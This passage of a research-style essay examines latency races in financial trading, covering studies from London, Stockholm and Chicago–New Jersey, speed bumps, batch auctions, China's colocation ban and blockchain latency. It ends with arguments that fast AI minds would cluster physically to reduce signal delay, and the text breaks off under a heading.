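The researchers chose the three-millisecond limit after talking to the regulator's supervisors and people in the industry, to allow for firms that are reasonably fast but lack the best equipment. But three milliseconds was more than a dozen times as long as a fast firm needed to see the result of a trade and respond to it, so some of the apparent losers may have been reacting to the winner. The information horizon rules this out, which makes the 17% figure easier to defend than the 42% figure.

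Other choices could push the estimate down or up. Requiring three participants instead of two lowers the saving to about 10%. But a firm that sees it is too late may not send a message at all, which leaves no failed message to count, and a longer window doesn't help find these races.

### From one exchange to the world

The researchers get their estimate of $5 billion a year by applying the tax of 0.42 basis points to share trading on nearly all the world's exchanges. For 2018 this gives $4.8 billion, which implies about $114 trillion of trading. They also tested different definitions of a race, and the smallest and largest values of the tax from those tests give a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy and volatile, their main estimate is about $7 billion.

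Over the 43 days in London, race profits rose and fell almost in proportion to the value of trading, which is some reason to scale them by trading value. But those days all come from one exchange, while nearly 60% of the worldwide total comes from three US exchange groups. A US share trades on many exchanges at once, so a price change on one can leave stale quotes on all the others, which could make the true figure higher. The trading data also overcount by including opening and closing auctions on some exchanges, and undercount by omitting off-exchange electronic trading, where sniping also happens. The total excludes futures, bonds and currencies. It is a rough estimate of the money at stake, and its range reflects only the uncertainty about how to define a race.

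Some people in the industry have disputed that latency races are worth much. In 2016 Bill Harts, who led a lobby group for high-frequency traders, said that "widespread latency arbitrage is a myth". *The myths around latency arbitrage* (2013), an article from FIA, a futures-industry association, disputed a University of Michigan estimate that the practice generated $21 billion. The London figures support some of these doubts about size. At the London rate, races on the three US exchange groups would have been worth about $2.8 billion in 2018, far less than $21 billion. Aquilina and colleagues also point out that adding up price differences between exchanges doesn't show which ones a trader could have exploited. But races account for a fifth of trading in Britain's largest companies, so it is hard to call them a myth.

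### The fastest firm in Stockholm

The London study measures what a race is worth but not how much a firm gains by moving up the speed ranking. Baron and colleagues studied that gain with Swedish regulatory data on 16 high-frequency firms trading 25 large shares from 2010 to 2014. They timed how quickly each firm sent an order after someone traded against one of its standing offers. The fastest firm's time fell from about 62 microseconds to 10 over that period.

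Firms outside the five fastest earned an average of about 10,900 Swedish kronor a day in trading revenue. A place in the top five was worth another 15,500, and first place a further 24,600. The fastest firm therefore earned about 51,000 kronor a day, nearly five times as much as firms outside the top five. Once the researchers accounted for rank, a firm's reaction time in microseconds no longer had a statistically significant effect on its revenue.

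The fastest firms earned more because they traded more, as one would expect if speed wins a larger share of the same opportunities. They did not reliably earn more on each krona they traded. Revenue did not become less concentrated over the five years, even though new firms entered and the leaders became much faster.

This is the most direct evidence so far that firms pay for being first rather than for being fast. However, the fastest firm may also be better managed, and the evidence measures revenue, not profit. The finding that firms did better after a faster connection moved them up the ranking is based on only seven firms that changed rank. That comparison left out firms that became faster without changing rank, which could have shown what absolute speed is worth by itself.

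### Measurements since 2015

No newer study appears to have repeated the London count with a full set of failed messages. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 instead look for signs of racing in data that are easier to get.

In *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026) examined the public feed for four large US shares from December 2023 to December 2025. The most common gap between events was about 29 microseconds, which they interpret as the time the exchange and a fast trader take to complete one round of news and response. In London in 2015, a full round typically took at least 180 microseconds. About a quarter of events in the US feed came too soon after the previous one to be a reaction to it. Some of these were competitors responding to the same signal, but others arrived close together by chance, and the feed doesn't show traders who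 lost a race. If a round now takes 29 microseconds, a count of races today would need a much shorter window than the London study used.

*Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) reports a similar pattern in CME's futures data, where separate transactions occur within a few microseconds of each other. Races are the leading explanation, but traders might be reacting to the previous transaction, or the exchange's own systems might be releasing orders in bursts. Researchers would need to know when each participant's order entered the exchange to distinguish between these explanations.

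Failed attempts are easier to find on blockchains, the shared public ledgers that record cryptocurrency transactions, so *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) uses them to study races. It notes that a failed attempt on a blockchain costs money, whereas traders on ordinary exchanges can cancel and resubmit orders for free. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) measured the delay between the first and second trades in an arbitrage on conventional cryptocurrency exchanges. On Binance, one of the largest, the most common delay for one type of arbitrage fell from 70–80 milliseconds to under 10. Profit per arbitrage also fell, unlike in the Chicago–New Jersey trade, where faster competition left the typical profit unchanged.

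*Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much high-frequency firms took other traders' offers and how much they supplied their own, across 8,314 US shares between 2010 and 2023. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on 2009 Nasdaq data that identified such firms' trades, then applied it to public data. When there were more opportunities for latency arbitrage, the firms took more and supplied less. A typical increase in taking (one standard deviation) went with spreads 38% wider, and the same increase in supplying went with spreads 28% narrower. The researchers caution against reading these figures as precise causal effects, because market conditions also influence how high-frequency firms trade.

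## Rain that interrupted the microwave links

Sniping and spreads both tend to increase when markets are volatile, so it is hard to tell how much one causes the other. Shkilko and Sokolov (2020), in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, used the weather to get around this problem. Rain and snow block microwaves, so a heavy shower anywhere between Chicago and New Jersey can interrupt the signal along a chain of radio towers. The firms using those towers then have to fall back on fibre, which took about two milliseconds longer one way, and they lose their speed advantage for reasons unrelated to the market.

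The main test covers 2011 and 2012, when only a small group of trading firms had access to the microwave networks.

### Eighty-three weather stations

Shkilko and Sokolov (2016) describe the design in detail in an earlier draft. They used records from 83 weather stations along the route, which measured rain and snow every 15 minutes. For each interval they added up all the stations' readings, because a narrow band of rain over Indiana breaks the whole link even if the rest of the route is dry. They counted rain or snow as heavy if the total was more than one standard deviation above average. About one interval in ten qualified, and a heavy spell lasted 49 minutes on average.

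They then compared trading in these intervals with trading at other times, allowing for market volatility. Their main sample was 100 of the most actively traded funds, half of which track US share indexes. A smaller sample contained five funds, including SPY, whose prices were already known to depend heavily on news from Chicago.

In his doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets*, Sokolov (2017) checked that rain slowed the news from Chicago. In dry weather, trading in the funds picked up five milliseconds after an isolated futures trade there, compared with seven in heavy rain. The extra two milliseconds match the difference in transmission time between radio and fibre.

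Industry insiders gave a similar account, according to Sokolov, suggesting that firms mostly switched off certain strategies during a disruption instead of running them over fibre. Fibre was still as fast as anything their competitors had, so those strategies apparently depended on having a speed advantage.

### Cheaper trading in bad weather

Adverse selection is the loss a quoting firm suffers because some of the people who trade with it have better or more recent information. Sniping is one cause. Shkilko and Sokolov measure it by splitting the cost of trading into two parts:

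effective spread = price impact + realised spread

The effective spread is again the gap between the trade price and the midpoint, but doubled to cover both a purchase and a sale. The price impact, which measures adverse selection, is twice the distance the midpoint moves against the quoting firm in the 15 seconds after the trade. The quoting firm keeps the rest, called the realised spread. Across the 100 funds, investors paid an average effective spread of 1.9 cents a share, of which quoting firms lost 0.6 cents to adverse selection and kept 1.3 cents.

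In the published version, adverse selection fell by up to 6.7% and trading costs by up to 5.2% when the microwave advantage disappeared. (In the drafts, both figures were about 7%.) On a 1.9-cent spread, 5.2% is about a tenth of a cent, which saves an investor who buys and sells 1,000 shares about a dollar. The London study's 17% estimate was much larger, but it was for ending all races. Rain removed only the microwave advantage, and firms could still race over fibre or react to news from within New Jersey.

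The 2016 draft gives results for several samples and locations, measured in standard deviations:

| Location of heavy rain or snow | Funds and period | Adverse selection | Effective spread | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole route | 100 funds, 2011–2012 | −0.047 | −0.043 | −0.118 |
| Whole route | 5 funds, 2011–2012 | −0.051 | −0.023 | −0.109 |
| Ohio only | 100 funds, 2011–2012 | −0.060 | −0.061 | −0.166 |
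| Colorado, Utah and Wyoming | 100 funds, 2011–2012 | 0.006 | −0.012 | −0.036 |
| Whole route | 100 funds, 2013–2014 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.016 |

None of the figures in the last two rows differs significantly from zero.

Rain in Chicago or New York might affect trading even without disrupting the microwave links, because other researchers have found that bad weather makes investors gloomier and slower to react to news. To separate the two effects, Shkilko and Sokolov looked at times when heavy rain fell in Ohio while both ends of the route were almost dry. All the microwave routes cross Ohio, but few financial firms are there. The effects were slightly larger than in the main test. Rain in Colorado, Utah and Wyoming, far from the towers, made no difference.

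Some of the saving arose simply because offers that fast firms would have sniped stayed in the order book for other investors. The number of trades fell, as expected if snipers had stopped. But quoting firms also seem to have competed harder. Shkilko and Sokolov (2017), in slides for a Bank of Canada workshop, report that traders priced their new offers 2–3% more aggressively.

In funds whose spread was already about one cent, the smallest step the rules allow, the spread had little room to narrow. Instead, investors found more shares on offer at the best prices. In the third of funds with the widest spreads, the effective spread fell more than three times as much, measured in standard deviations.

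Rain had no significant effect on the Chicago futures market. Prices there usually moved before prices in New Jersey, so news from New Jersey seldom made a futures quote stale.

### Fast prices for any subscriber

On 21 December 2012 Quincy Data (2012) announced that it was selling price data from the Chicago and New York markets, delivered over the McKay Brothers microwave network. Until then, according to Sokolov, microwave companies had sold capacity on their networks to select traders. Quincy Data's service let any firm buy the data for a modest fee. Customers could choose individual data feeds and sign three-month contracts, and small companies got a discount. One of its executives said that firms could compete "without being forced into an arms race". Other providers soon copied the service.

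Traders will pay more for prices that few others have. As Sokolov understands it, McKay Brothers still opened up its link because it expected to earn more from many customers than from a few, and to keep them as long as its network stayed ahead. CME Group's *Quincy Data*, a page in its supplier directory, lists the service in data centres in the United States and four European countries.

After the opening, bad weather stopped making trading cheaper. The estimates for 2013 and 2014 are precise enough to rule out effects as large as those of the previous two years. Heavy rain presumably still delayed news from Chicago by about two milliseconds, but now it did so for all the subscribers at once. This suggests that the delay mattered little to investors and that the earlier harm came from the gap between firms. Sokolov also mentions that some traders were switching from microwaves to more reliable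 lasers, which may have contributed to the change.

Shkilko and Sokolov also compared the three months from September 2012 with the three months from February 2013. Adverse selection, trading costs and volatility were lower after the opening. In the published version, they add that gains from trade, the total benefit that buyers and sellers get from trading with each other, increased.

This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the rain, because the opening happened once and affected every fund at the same time, while bad weather removed and restored the advantage repeatedly. As Sokolov warns, something else could have caused the change after the opening. The result for trading volume also depended on the method. Volume rose in the 2016 draft but did not change significantly in the thesis, which allowed for a trend over time.

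Quincy's service gave many firms nearly the same two-millisecond lead that a few had held, but the fastest firms kept competing over microseconds, and nine networks were still running in 2020. Quincy delivered its prices only inside the exchanges' data centres, so subscribers still had to rent space near the matching engine even though they no longer needed their own towers.

### A faster connection in Stockholm

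*Trading Fast and Slow* (Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues, 2015) found that a speed advantage made trading cheaper in Stockholm. In September 2012, Nasdaq's exchange there offered co-located firms a faster connection for an extra fee. The exchange advertised that this connection would cut the time between sending an order and receiving confirmation by more than 20%.

After the upgrade, the effective spread fell by 2.0%, which reduced the average spread on a trade worth 500,000 Swedish kronor from 420 to 412 kronor. The value of shares on offer at the best prices rose by 8%. Trading conditions improved even for traders without co-location.

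Brogaard and colleagues found that the buyers of the faster connection were mainly market makers. They used it partly to withdraw stale quotes before anyone could snipe them, but they benefited mainly from managing their holdings. A market maker that has bought many more shares than it has sold will lose money if the price falls, so it usually bids less until it has sold some. The firms that upgraded could control this risk better and kept offering competitive prices even when their holdings were large. Some of this gain would probably remain if every firm had the same connection, because a firm that can adjust its quotes sooner takes less risk whatever its rivals do.

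Slower firms that offered quotes did less well. In a draft, Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues (2013) examined trades in 30 large shares during October 2012. Five minutes after someone took their quotes, co-located traders were ahead by an average of 0.13 basis points, while the others were behind by 0.65. They also found that adverse selection increased for traders without co-location after the upgrade. A slow firm could therefore pay less when it accepted other firms' quotes but lose more when others accepted its own.

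The Stockholm upgrade was a single event, like the opening of the microwave data. The draft compares only the four weeks before the upgrade with the four weeks after, and the exchange changed its rules for modifying orders between the two periods.

### How speed can help in one market and hurt in another

Suppose news makes a firm's quotes stale 100 times a day, $10 is at stake each time, and one rival tries to snipe them. If both firms are equally fast, each wins half the races:

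| Who has the faster connection | Times the quoting firm is sniped | Its daily loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sniper | 100 | $1,000 |
| Neither firm | 50 | $500 |
| Both firms | 50 | $500 |
| Only the quoting firm | 0 | $0 |

Rain disrupted the sniper's faster connection, and opening the data to other firms gave the quoting firm the same speed. Each change reduces the loss from $1,000 to $500. In Stockholm, the quoting firms were the main buyers of extra speed, which moved the market toward the case in the last row of the table.

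The race model of Budish and colleagues would not predict a narrower spread in any of these cases. In that model, a firm fast enough to protect its quotes could also make money by sniping, so it charges investors a spread that makes up for the sniping profit it forgoes. The rain results make more sense if some firms specialise in quoting and narrow their spreads when they lose less to snipers, or if nobody fully replaces the snipers who stop during a storm.

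Real firms also use their speed both to update their own quotes and to snipe quotes that others have left behind. In the published rain study, firms with microwave access did both when news arrived from Chicago. In Stockholm, co-located traders supplied the quote in a little under half of their trades. The effect on everyone else therefore depends on how firms divide their speed between the two uses and on how much of the quoting slower firms do. In their research review *Is Trading Fast Dangerous?*, Foucault and Moinas (2018) conclude that faster trading increases both adverse selection and competition among firms that offer quotes.

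The type of connection may explain the different results. According to Sokolov, the Stockholm researchers suggest that co-location appeals most to market makers, while links between cities may attract firms that want to snipe. But *Fast and furious*, by Rzayev, Ibikunle and Steffen, found that faster trading between Frankfurt and London improved trading conditions in 2017 and 2018. Microwaves covered that route in about 2.3 milliseconds one way, compared with 4.2 through fibre. Volatility rose, but the researchers judged that the benefits outweighed the increase.

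Rzayev and colleagues point to the number of firms with access. By 2017 many firms could afford microwave data, whereas only a few had it between Chicago and New Jersey in 2011. They cite a theoretical model in which a few fast firms prefer to snipe, but many fast firms compete by offering better quotes. This explanation also fits Stockholm, where any co-located firm could buy the upgrade. However, their measure of speed combines the links between the cities with the exchanges' computers and the traders' own reaction times, so it doesn't cleanly test the explanation.

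### Two readings of the rain study

Critics of high-frequency trading welcomed the rain study. The brokerage Themis Trading presented it on its blog as a test of the theory that more speed improves markets. Bill Harts, the industry lobbyist who had called widespread latency arbitrage a myth, argued in *Raining on Their Parade* (2016) that the critics had misread the study. In his view, it showed that markets work better when everyone has access to fast tools.

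The disappearance of the rain effect after 2012 supports Harts's point about access. But he also claims that the study covers the period before microwaves and shows market quality returning to its earlier level. It can't show that, because its data begin in January 2011, when the first network was already running. Investors paid less both when everyone was fast and when everyone was equally slow, so the study also gives no reason to prefer the fast market, which needed the towers.

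## Trading rules meant to reduce the reward for being near

An exchange can make a small time lead less valuable by giving up serial processing, the rule that lets a firm one microsecond ahead take all the profit, even though it can't shorten the time light takes to travel from Aurora to Carteret.

### An auction every 100 milliseconds

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would execute orders together at one price, say every 100 milliseconds. According to Budish (2023), in the conference slides *Viewpoint*, the aim is to turn competition on speed into competition on price.

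Within an interval, it makes no difference whose message came first. Suppose one firm's messages arrive 100 microseconds before its rival's. The lead helps only if an auction closes during those 100 microseconds, so that the slower firm has to wait for the next one. Auctions close once every 100,000 microseconds, so if news can break at any moment, the chance is

100 / 100,000 = 1 in 1,000

The same division gives the share of races that other leads would decide:

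| Lead over the rival | Auction every 1 ms | Auction every 10 ms | Auction every 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 µs (a common margin in London in 2015) | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 100 µs | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2.5 ms (microwave over Spread's cable in 2012) | 100% | 25% | 2.5% |

Firm A therefore nearly always has time to withdraw its stale offer of 500 shares at $100.02 before anyone can take it. Even if A fails to do so, the snipers no longer get the shares cheaply. Suppose the shares are worth $100.04, and B bids $100.03 for 500 of them while C bids $100.04. At $100.03, buyers want 1,000 shares and only 500 are for sale, so the auction price rises to $100.04. C gets the shares but makes no profit, B gets nothing even if its bid arrived first, and A receives the full value of what it sold.

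A sniper still makes money if it is the only one to get its order in before an auction closes. With 100 races a day worth $10 each, a firm that is 100 microseconds ahead of everyone earns $1,000 a day under the present rule. Under the auctions it would earn about $1 a day, too little to cover the cost of a radio tower.

Distance still matters in these auctions. A computer beside the matching engine can revise its order until the last moment, while one in Aurora has to send its final order to Carteret about four milliseconds earlier, so it can't react to news in the last 4% of each interval. Investors also wait 50 milliseconds on average for a trade, which matters little to a person but could matter to a program trading in several markets at once.

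Researchers have proposed much longer intervals. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues, 2026) cites a calculation by Fricke and Gerig that puts the best interval for a typical large US share at a few seconds. It also cites Wah and Wellman, who found that batching orders brings gains besides ending sniping, because more buyers and sellers meet at the same time. However, *Latency-Aware Resource Allocation over Heterogeneous Networks* (Alqithami, 2026) cites evidence that batching makes trading easier but can make prices more volatile.

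### IEX's coil of fibre

IEX, a US share exchange, kept the usual first-come, first-served rule but put a coil of fibre between traders and its matching engine. The coil delays each incoming order by about 350 microseconds, the time light takes to travel through 70 km of fibre. Traders call such a delay a speed bump.

The coil mainly protects pegged orders, whose prices the exchange keeps in line with the market, for example halfway between the best buying and selling prices. Suppose a price changes in Mahwah, 34 km from IEX's engine in Secaucus. The new price takes 113 microseconds to arrive by radio and at least 170 by fibre. If IEX gets its prices by fibre, then without the coil a sniper with a radio link could take a pegged order at the old price before IEX received the new one. With the coil, the sniper's order reaches the engine no earlier than 463 microseconds after the change. IEX's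 own price data doesn't pass through the coil, so the exchange has almost 300 microseconds to reprice the pegged order.

An ordinary offer at a fixed price gets no such protection. A's cancellation and B's order to buy both go through the coil, and whichever enters first comes out first. The race ends 350 microseconds later, but the delay doesn't change who wins, so B has as much reason as before to rent space beside the entrance. IEX has also extended the protection to some offers that other traders can see, by introducing a type of quote that it reprices when a formula signals that the market is about to move.

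A delay at one exchange can also worsen trading conditions on others. Adadurov and colleagues describe a model by Brolley and Cimon in which the delay concentrates informed trading on the exchange without one. If that happens, spreads would narrow on the delayed exchange partly because they had widened on the other, and a study of only the delayed exchange would overstate the rule's benefits.

### Delaying only the takers

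An exchange can instead delay orders that would take a quote and process cancellations immediately. If the delay is 350 microseconds, A can cancel in time whenever it reacts less than 350 microseconds after the fastest sniper. Being a few microseconds faster would then rarely help a sniper, and A could quote safely without the best equipment.

But A can use the same head start against ordinary investors. Suppose a pension fund wants 1,500 shares and sends orders for 500 to each of three exchanges, one of which has the delay. The first two orders trade at once. A sees those trades, concludes that a large investor is buying, and withdraws its offer at the third exchange while the fund's order is still waiting, so the fund can't buy the shares it saw offered there. A batch auction protects A from snipers without giving it this head start over the fund, because A's cancellation and the fund's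 order face the same deadline.

Alqithami considers two further designs, for auctions of network capacity and computing time. One holds back nearby bidders' messages until the most distant bidder's could have arrived, which is fair but makes everyone as slow as the farthest participant. In the paper's simulated internet, one-way delays ranged from 0.3 to 89.2 milliseconds.

Alqithami's own proposal makes nobody wait. It reduces each bid according to its slack, the time by which it could beat the deadline:

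counted bid = bid × e^(−λ × slack)

where λ sets how harshly the auction treats spare time. As an invented example, take λ = 0.001 per millisecond. A nearby bidder offers $100 with 80 milliseconds to spare, which counts as $92.31. A distant bidder offers $95 with 10 milliseconds to spare, which counts as $94.05 and wins. The price of neutralising distance is that the item sometimes goes to someone who values it less. In simulations of internet and satellite networks, the winners' bids were worth about 99.6% of the best possible, and the profit from a shorter delay fell to zero. Bidders would want to appear farther away than they are, though, so the design needs somebody trustworthy to measure the delays.

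### Why exchanges keep selling speed

Exchanges hold back from offering batch auctions because they earn money from selling speed, according to Adadurov and colleagues' summary of *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, by Budish, Lee and Shim. They hold back even though an exchange that offered the auctions ought to attract a lot of business if, as the London data suggest, they would save large investors up to 17% of their trading costs.

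Brokers can send an order for a share to any of a dozen or more exchanges, so competition keeps trading fees low. But only the New York Stock Exchange can sell a port on its network in Mahwah. Firms that race there have to buy one, so the exchange can charge them part of what they expect to win.

Suppose two exchanges each earn $100 million a year from co-location and data, and nothing from trading fees. One switches to batch auctions, and investors who like the narrower spreads pay it $150 million in fees. Then its rival copies the design. Competition between the two drives the fees back down, and nobody needs to buy speed from either exchange. An exchange that expects its rival to follow quickly is therefore better off not switching and keeping its $100 million.

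A new exchange has no such income to lose, but it faces the same imitators and has to persuade traders to learn new rules. TXSE was a new exchange, but its equal-length cables suggest that it also expected its customers to race.

On this account, a regulator is more likely than an exchange to make a change big enough to end the race. Budish estimates that on the order of $10 billion a year is at stake worldwide.

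### China moves the servers out

On 19 January 2026, Reuters' *China curbs ‘flash boys’ access to exchange data, sources say* reported that China's securities regulator had asked brokers to remove servers dedicated to particular clients from the exchanges' data centres. According to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *China Clamps Down on High-Speed Traders, Removing Servers*, futures exchanges in Shanghai and Guangzhou had already passed the order on to brokers. The Shanghai Futures Exchange wanted high-speed clients' servers removed by the end of the following month. Asia Times (2026) reports that the change affects foreign firms including Citadel Securities, Jane Street and Jump Trading, as well as a domestic industry that had about 1,600 high-frequency accounts in mid-2025.

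Both January reports relied on unnamed people, but later notices to brokers confirm the policy and extend it to shares. 方, 周 and 梁 (2026), in *独家｜上交所行动之后深交所也将切换交易线路，周边机房已“供应紧张”*, a report for the business news outlet Yicai, give the timetable as brokers described it in August:

| Step in 2026 | Shanghai Stock Exchange | Shenzhen Stock Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to brokers | 28 March | 3 July |
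| Lines inside the data centre close | End of June for orders, 31 July for prices | Expected on 7 August |
| Last cabinets leave | Expected by the end of September | Expected by early October |

Brokers in China now have to connect from outside the exchanges' data centers, over lines with a round-trip time of at least two milliseconds. Finance Magnates' *China to Squeeze HFTs out of Exchange Data Centers* says no other major market has both removed servers and imposed a fixed delay.

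Traders responded by renting the nearest space they could find. *Brokers must shift HFT servers after China colocation ban* (Risk.net) describes a rush for data centres near the futures exchanges. Yicai's *一柜难求，局域网交易线路关闭，“近交易所”机房租金暴涨* (2026) describes the same rush around the Shanghai Stock Exchange's data centre in Jinqiao, where the rent for a standard four-kilowatt cabinet nearby rose from about 7,000 yuan a month to about 10,000. Some firms said rents had doubled, and one hall 3 km from the exchange had sold out.

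Being near may still help, because the notice sets a minimum of two milliseconds but no maximum, and longer lines tend to have more variable delays. If the exchange padded every line to exactly two milliseconds, a server 3 km away would have no advantage over one 100 km away, since light can cover 200 km of fibre and return in that time. It also matters whether the exchange tops each line up to two milliseconds or adds two milliseconds to whatever the line already takes. *交易所接入规范落地，券商服务器柜台迎调整，量化机构寻求机房解决方案* (杨, 2026) quotes a fund manager who says that Shanghai has "added" two milliseconds to its price data. If the delay is added to every line in this way, a firm 3 km away still beats one 30 km away by the same 270 microseconds on each round trip.

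Rents may be higher than nearness alone now justifies, because hundreds of firms had to find space for their machines in Shanghai within six months, and landlords were already rationing it in March and April. Still, the exchanges kept ranking orders by price and then by time, so firms had a reason to look for the next-nearest building. One manager told 第一财经 that funds competing for small profits care about their position relative to each other, and that the move would hardly affect them if everyone had to leave.

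The change has had little visible effect on investors so far, good or bad. 财联社's *交易所关停局域网行情通道后，市场最关注这六个变化带来的影响* (2026), a news agency's account of the first week, reports that turnover in mainland shares dipped to 2.01 trillion yuan on 3 August and passed 2.2 trillion the next day. It predicts that richer firms will keep competing through better lines and routing. Three days of turnover figures can't show whether spreads narrowed, and most Chinese quantitative funds trade too slowly for two milliseconds to matter.

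### Blockchains already use batches

Computers called validators run Ethereum, the largest blockchain for programs that trade and lend. Each validator has put up a deposit, known as its stake. The network processes transactions in blocks, picking one validator at random to propose each block while others vote on it. Blocks are 12 seconds apart, so a lead of 100 microseconds should count for almost nothing.

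Sniping thrives on Ethereum anyway. Many traders there use liquidity pools, programs that hold two currencies and quote a price based on how much of each they have. A pool changes its price only when someone trades with it, and it can't withdraw a quote, so its quote can stay stale for most of a block after the price on Binance moves. Snipers compete by offering more money, as in a batch auction, but the money goes to the people who assemble the block, as fees for putting the snipers' transactions first. The pool still sells at its old price. Batching helps a firm like A only if the auction also passes the higher price on to A.

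Shorter blocks would reduce each loss. Adadurov and colleagues compared four pools with Binance from June to August 2026 and found that updating every second instead of every 12 seconds would cut the expected price move between updates by 84.5%. The cut would be 71% if prices moved as smoothly as textbook models assume. But in earlier simulations by some of the same researchers, one-second updates raised the number of arbitrage trades more than sixfold.

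Validators also cluster. *The Price of Decentralization, Paid Twice* (2026) finds 55% of Ethereum's stake within 40 milliseconds of a single hub. The figure is 72% on Solana, a rival blockchain with much faster blocks. A region around Amsterdam, London and Frankfurt, no more than 10 milliseconds across, holds 37.5% of Solana's stake. Controlling a third of that stake would take the 19 largest validators, or all the validators in just one or two regions.

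This crowding is looser than in Mahwah. Even if the 40 milliseconds is a round trip, light can travel 4,000 km each way through fibre in that time, enough to cover most of Europe. Some of the crowding surely has nothing to do with latency, since western Europe has many data centres and many people who run validators.

*Geographical Centralization Resilience in Ethereum's Block-Building Paradigms* (2025) models two reasons for validators to care about their location. A validator proposing a block needs the other validators to receive the block in time to vote for it, so being near them helps. The proposer also earns more from a block built on fresh information, so it gains from being near sources such as large exchanges. Choosing proposers at random removes the race to propose a block, but it doesn't remove either of these advantages.

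A different rule could pull validators apart. In *On the Geographic Incentives of Multiple Concurrent Proposers* (2026), several validators propose at the same time and compete to be the first to include each user's transaction. If users live all over the map, a validator that moves closer to some of them gets their transactions first. The paper proves that n validators will not all stay in one place if the ratio of delay per kilometre on their private links to delay on the public internet is below

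1 − 2/n

Radio takes about two thirds as long as fibre over the same distance, so if the users were on straight fibre, seven validators with radio links would be enough. Here the reward for arriving first spreads the machines out because the messages they race to receive come from everywhere, whereas the traders in New Jersey crowd together because their messages all go to one engine.

### Tokyo and the wait for votes

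Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on its own blockchain, is the closest thing to a test of 100-millisecond batches. In July 2026 it handled $6.6 billion a day in perpetual futures (futures contracts with no end date). In *Public Trader Identity*, Zhai (2026) measured 22.7 million gaps between its blocks that month and found a median of 67.6 milliseconds.

Hyperliquid executes the orders in each block by price and then by time, rather than in an auction, so a sniper still pays the old price for a stale quote. Getting into an earlier block matters too. A signal from London needs at least 48 milliseconds to travel the roughly 9,600 km through fibre to Tokyo, where much of the network is. By the same division as before, a trader in Tokyo who reacts to the same news at the same moment as one in London would reach an earlier block about 70% of the time.

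Within Tokyo, small leads are worth much less. According to the exchange's documentation, as reported in *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (2026), a trader near the validators typically waits 0.2 seconds for a response to an order, but one order in a hundred takes 0.9 seconds or more. Shortening a cable to save a microsecond is hardly worthwhile when the network's own delay varies by hundreds of milliseconds.

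Validators have their own reasons to be in Tokyo. Hyperliquid recommends the region to them, and most of the computers that newcomers first connect to are there, according to *Diagnosing High-Performance BFT Consensus via Mixture Modeling of Block Time Distributions* (2026). At the time of the paper's measurements, 14 of the network's 21 validators had to agree on each block, so every block had to wait for the fourteenth reply. Validators can also vote to suspend one that responds too slowly, and it earns nothing until it returns. They gather because they have to wait for each other's votes, not because they are racing for a prize, and changing how the exchange ranks orders would not shorten that wait.

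### How far from the engine a firm could move

One way to compare the rules is by how far from the exchange a trading firm could keep its servers without losing much. The distances below assume that news breaks at the exchange and that signals travel through straight fibre, so a firm's lag is its round-trip time.

| Rule | What a 100-microsecond lead wins | Distance a firm can afford |
|---|---|---|
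| First message wins | The whole prize | Metres |
| Same delay for everyone, ordinary quotes | The whole prize | Metres from where the delay begins |
| 350 µs delay for takers only | Nothing, if the quoting firm keeps up | 35 km for the quoting firm |
| Auction every 100 ms | A thousandth of the prize | 100 km, if it accepts being late for 1% of auctions |
| Every line padded to a 2 ms round trip | The whole prize, but only a faster machine can provide the lead | 200 km |
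| 2 ms added to every line | The whole prize | Metres |

Batch auctions would therefore remove nearly all the reward for being in the same building, but much less of the reward for being in the same region. When news broke in Carteret, a firm in Aurora that relied on fibre would still miss the next auction there about 12% of the time. To bring that down to 1%, the exchange would have to hold auctions about 1.2 seconds apart.

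## The argument that fast AI systems would gather in one place

Trading firms put their computers close to an exchange's machine, whereas some writers on the future of AI have predicted that very fast minds will gather close to one another. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that fast minds that often need to interact would have reason to move close together, to avoid waiting for each other's messages. The economist Robin Hanson expects fast minds to crowd into a few cities.

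### How close fast minds would have to be

Both writers discuss emulations, computer models that copy a human brain closely enough to think like it. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's example of an emulation that runs at 10,000 times human speed and sees a dropped teacup take several hours to fall. To that emulation, the 8-millisecond round trip between Aurora and New Jersey would feel like 80 seconds. At a million times human speed, it would feel like more than two hours.

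Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, calls these emulations "ems" and expects them typically to run at about 1,000 times human speed. He thinks two ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality if the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time. At 1,000 times human speed, they must be within 15 km of each other, so that light can make the round trip in a tenth of a millisecond. He expects ems to fill a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while" (MIT IDE, *Q&A with Robin Hanson*).

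Hanson thinks ems would gain from crowding into cities for much the same reasons as people do. Signal delay isn't the initial draw, but it limits how far a city can spread before its faster residents have trouble talking across it.

Keith Henson, an early campaigner for space settlement, predicted much smaller communities. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* (Henson, 2012), he assumed minds would run a million times faster than people and would tolerate waiting what felt like two seconds for a reply. Each community would then fit on a sphere 300 metres across, with room for about 28 million minds, each the size of a coffee cup. As early evidence, he pointed to trading programs that must run close to stock exchanges' computers.

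The two writers' limits on felt delay lead to very different distances:

| Speed of thought | Farthest partner if a reply must feel instant (0.1 s, Hanson) | Farthest partner if a pause is acceptable (2 s, Henson) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 15,000 km | 300,000 km |
| 1,000 times human | 15 km | 300 km |
| 1,000,000 times human | 15 m | 300 m |

The distance between Aurora and Carteret would start to be a problem for minds only 13 times as fast as people under Hanson's limit, but about 250 times as fast under Henson's.

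Applied to an AI collective, a group of AI systems working together on shared aims, the argument has three steps:

1. The faster a system thinks, the more a fixed delay costs it.
2. Members of a collective have to exchange messages often.
3. Members will therefore move close together.

### What a fast mind loses by waiting

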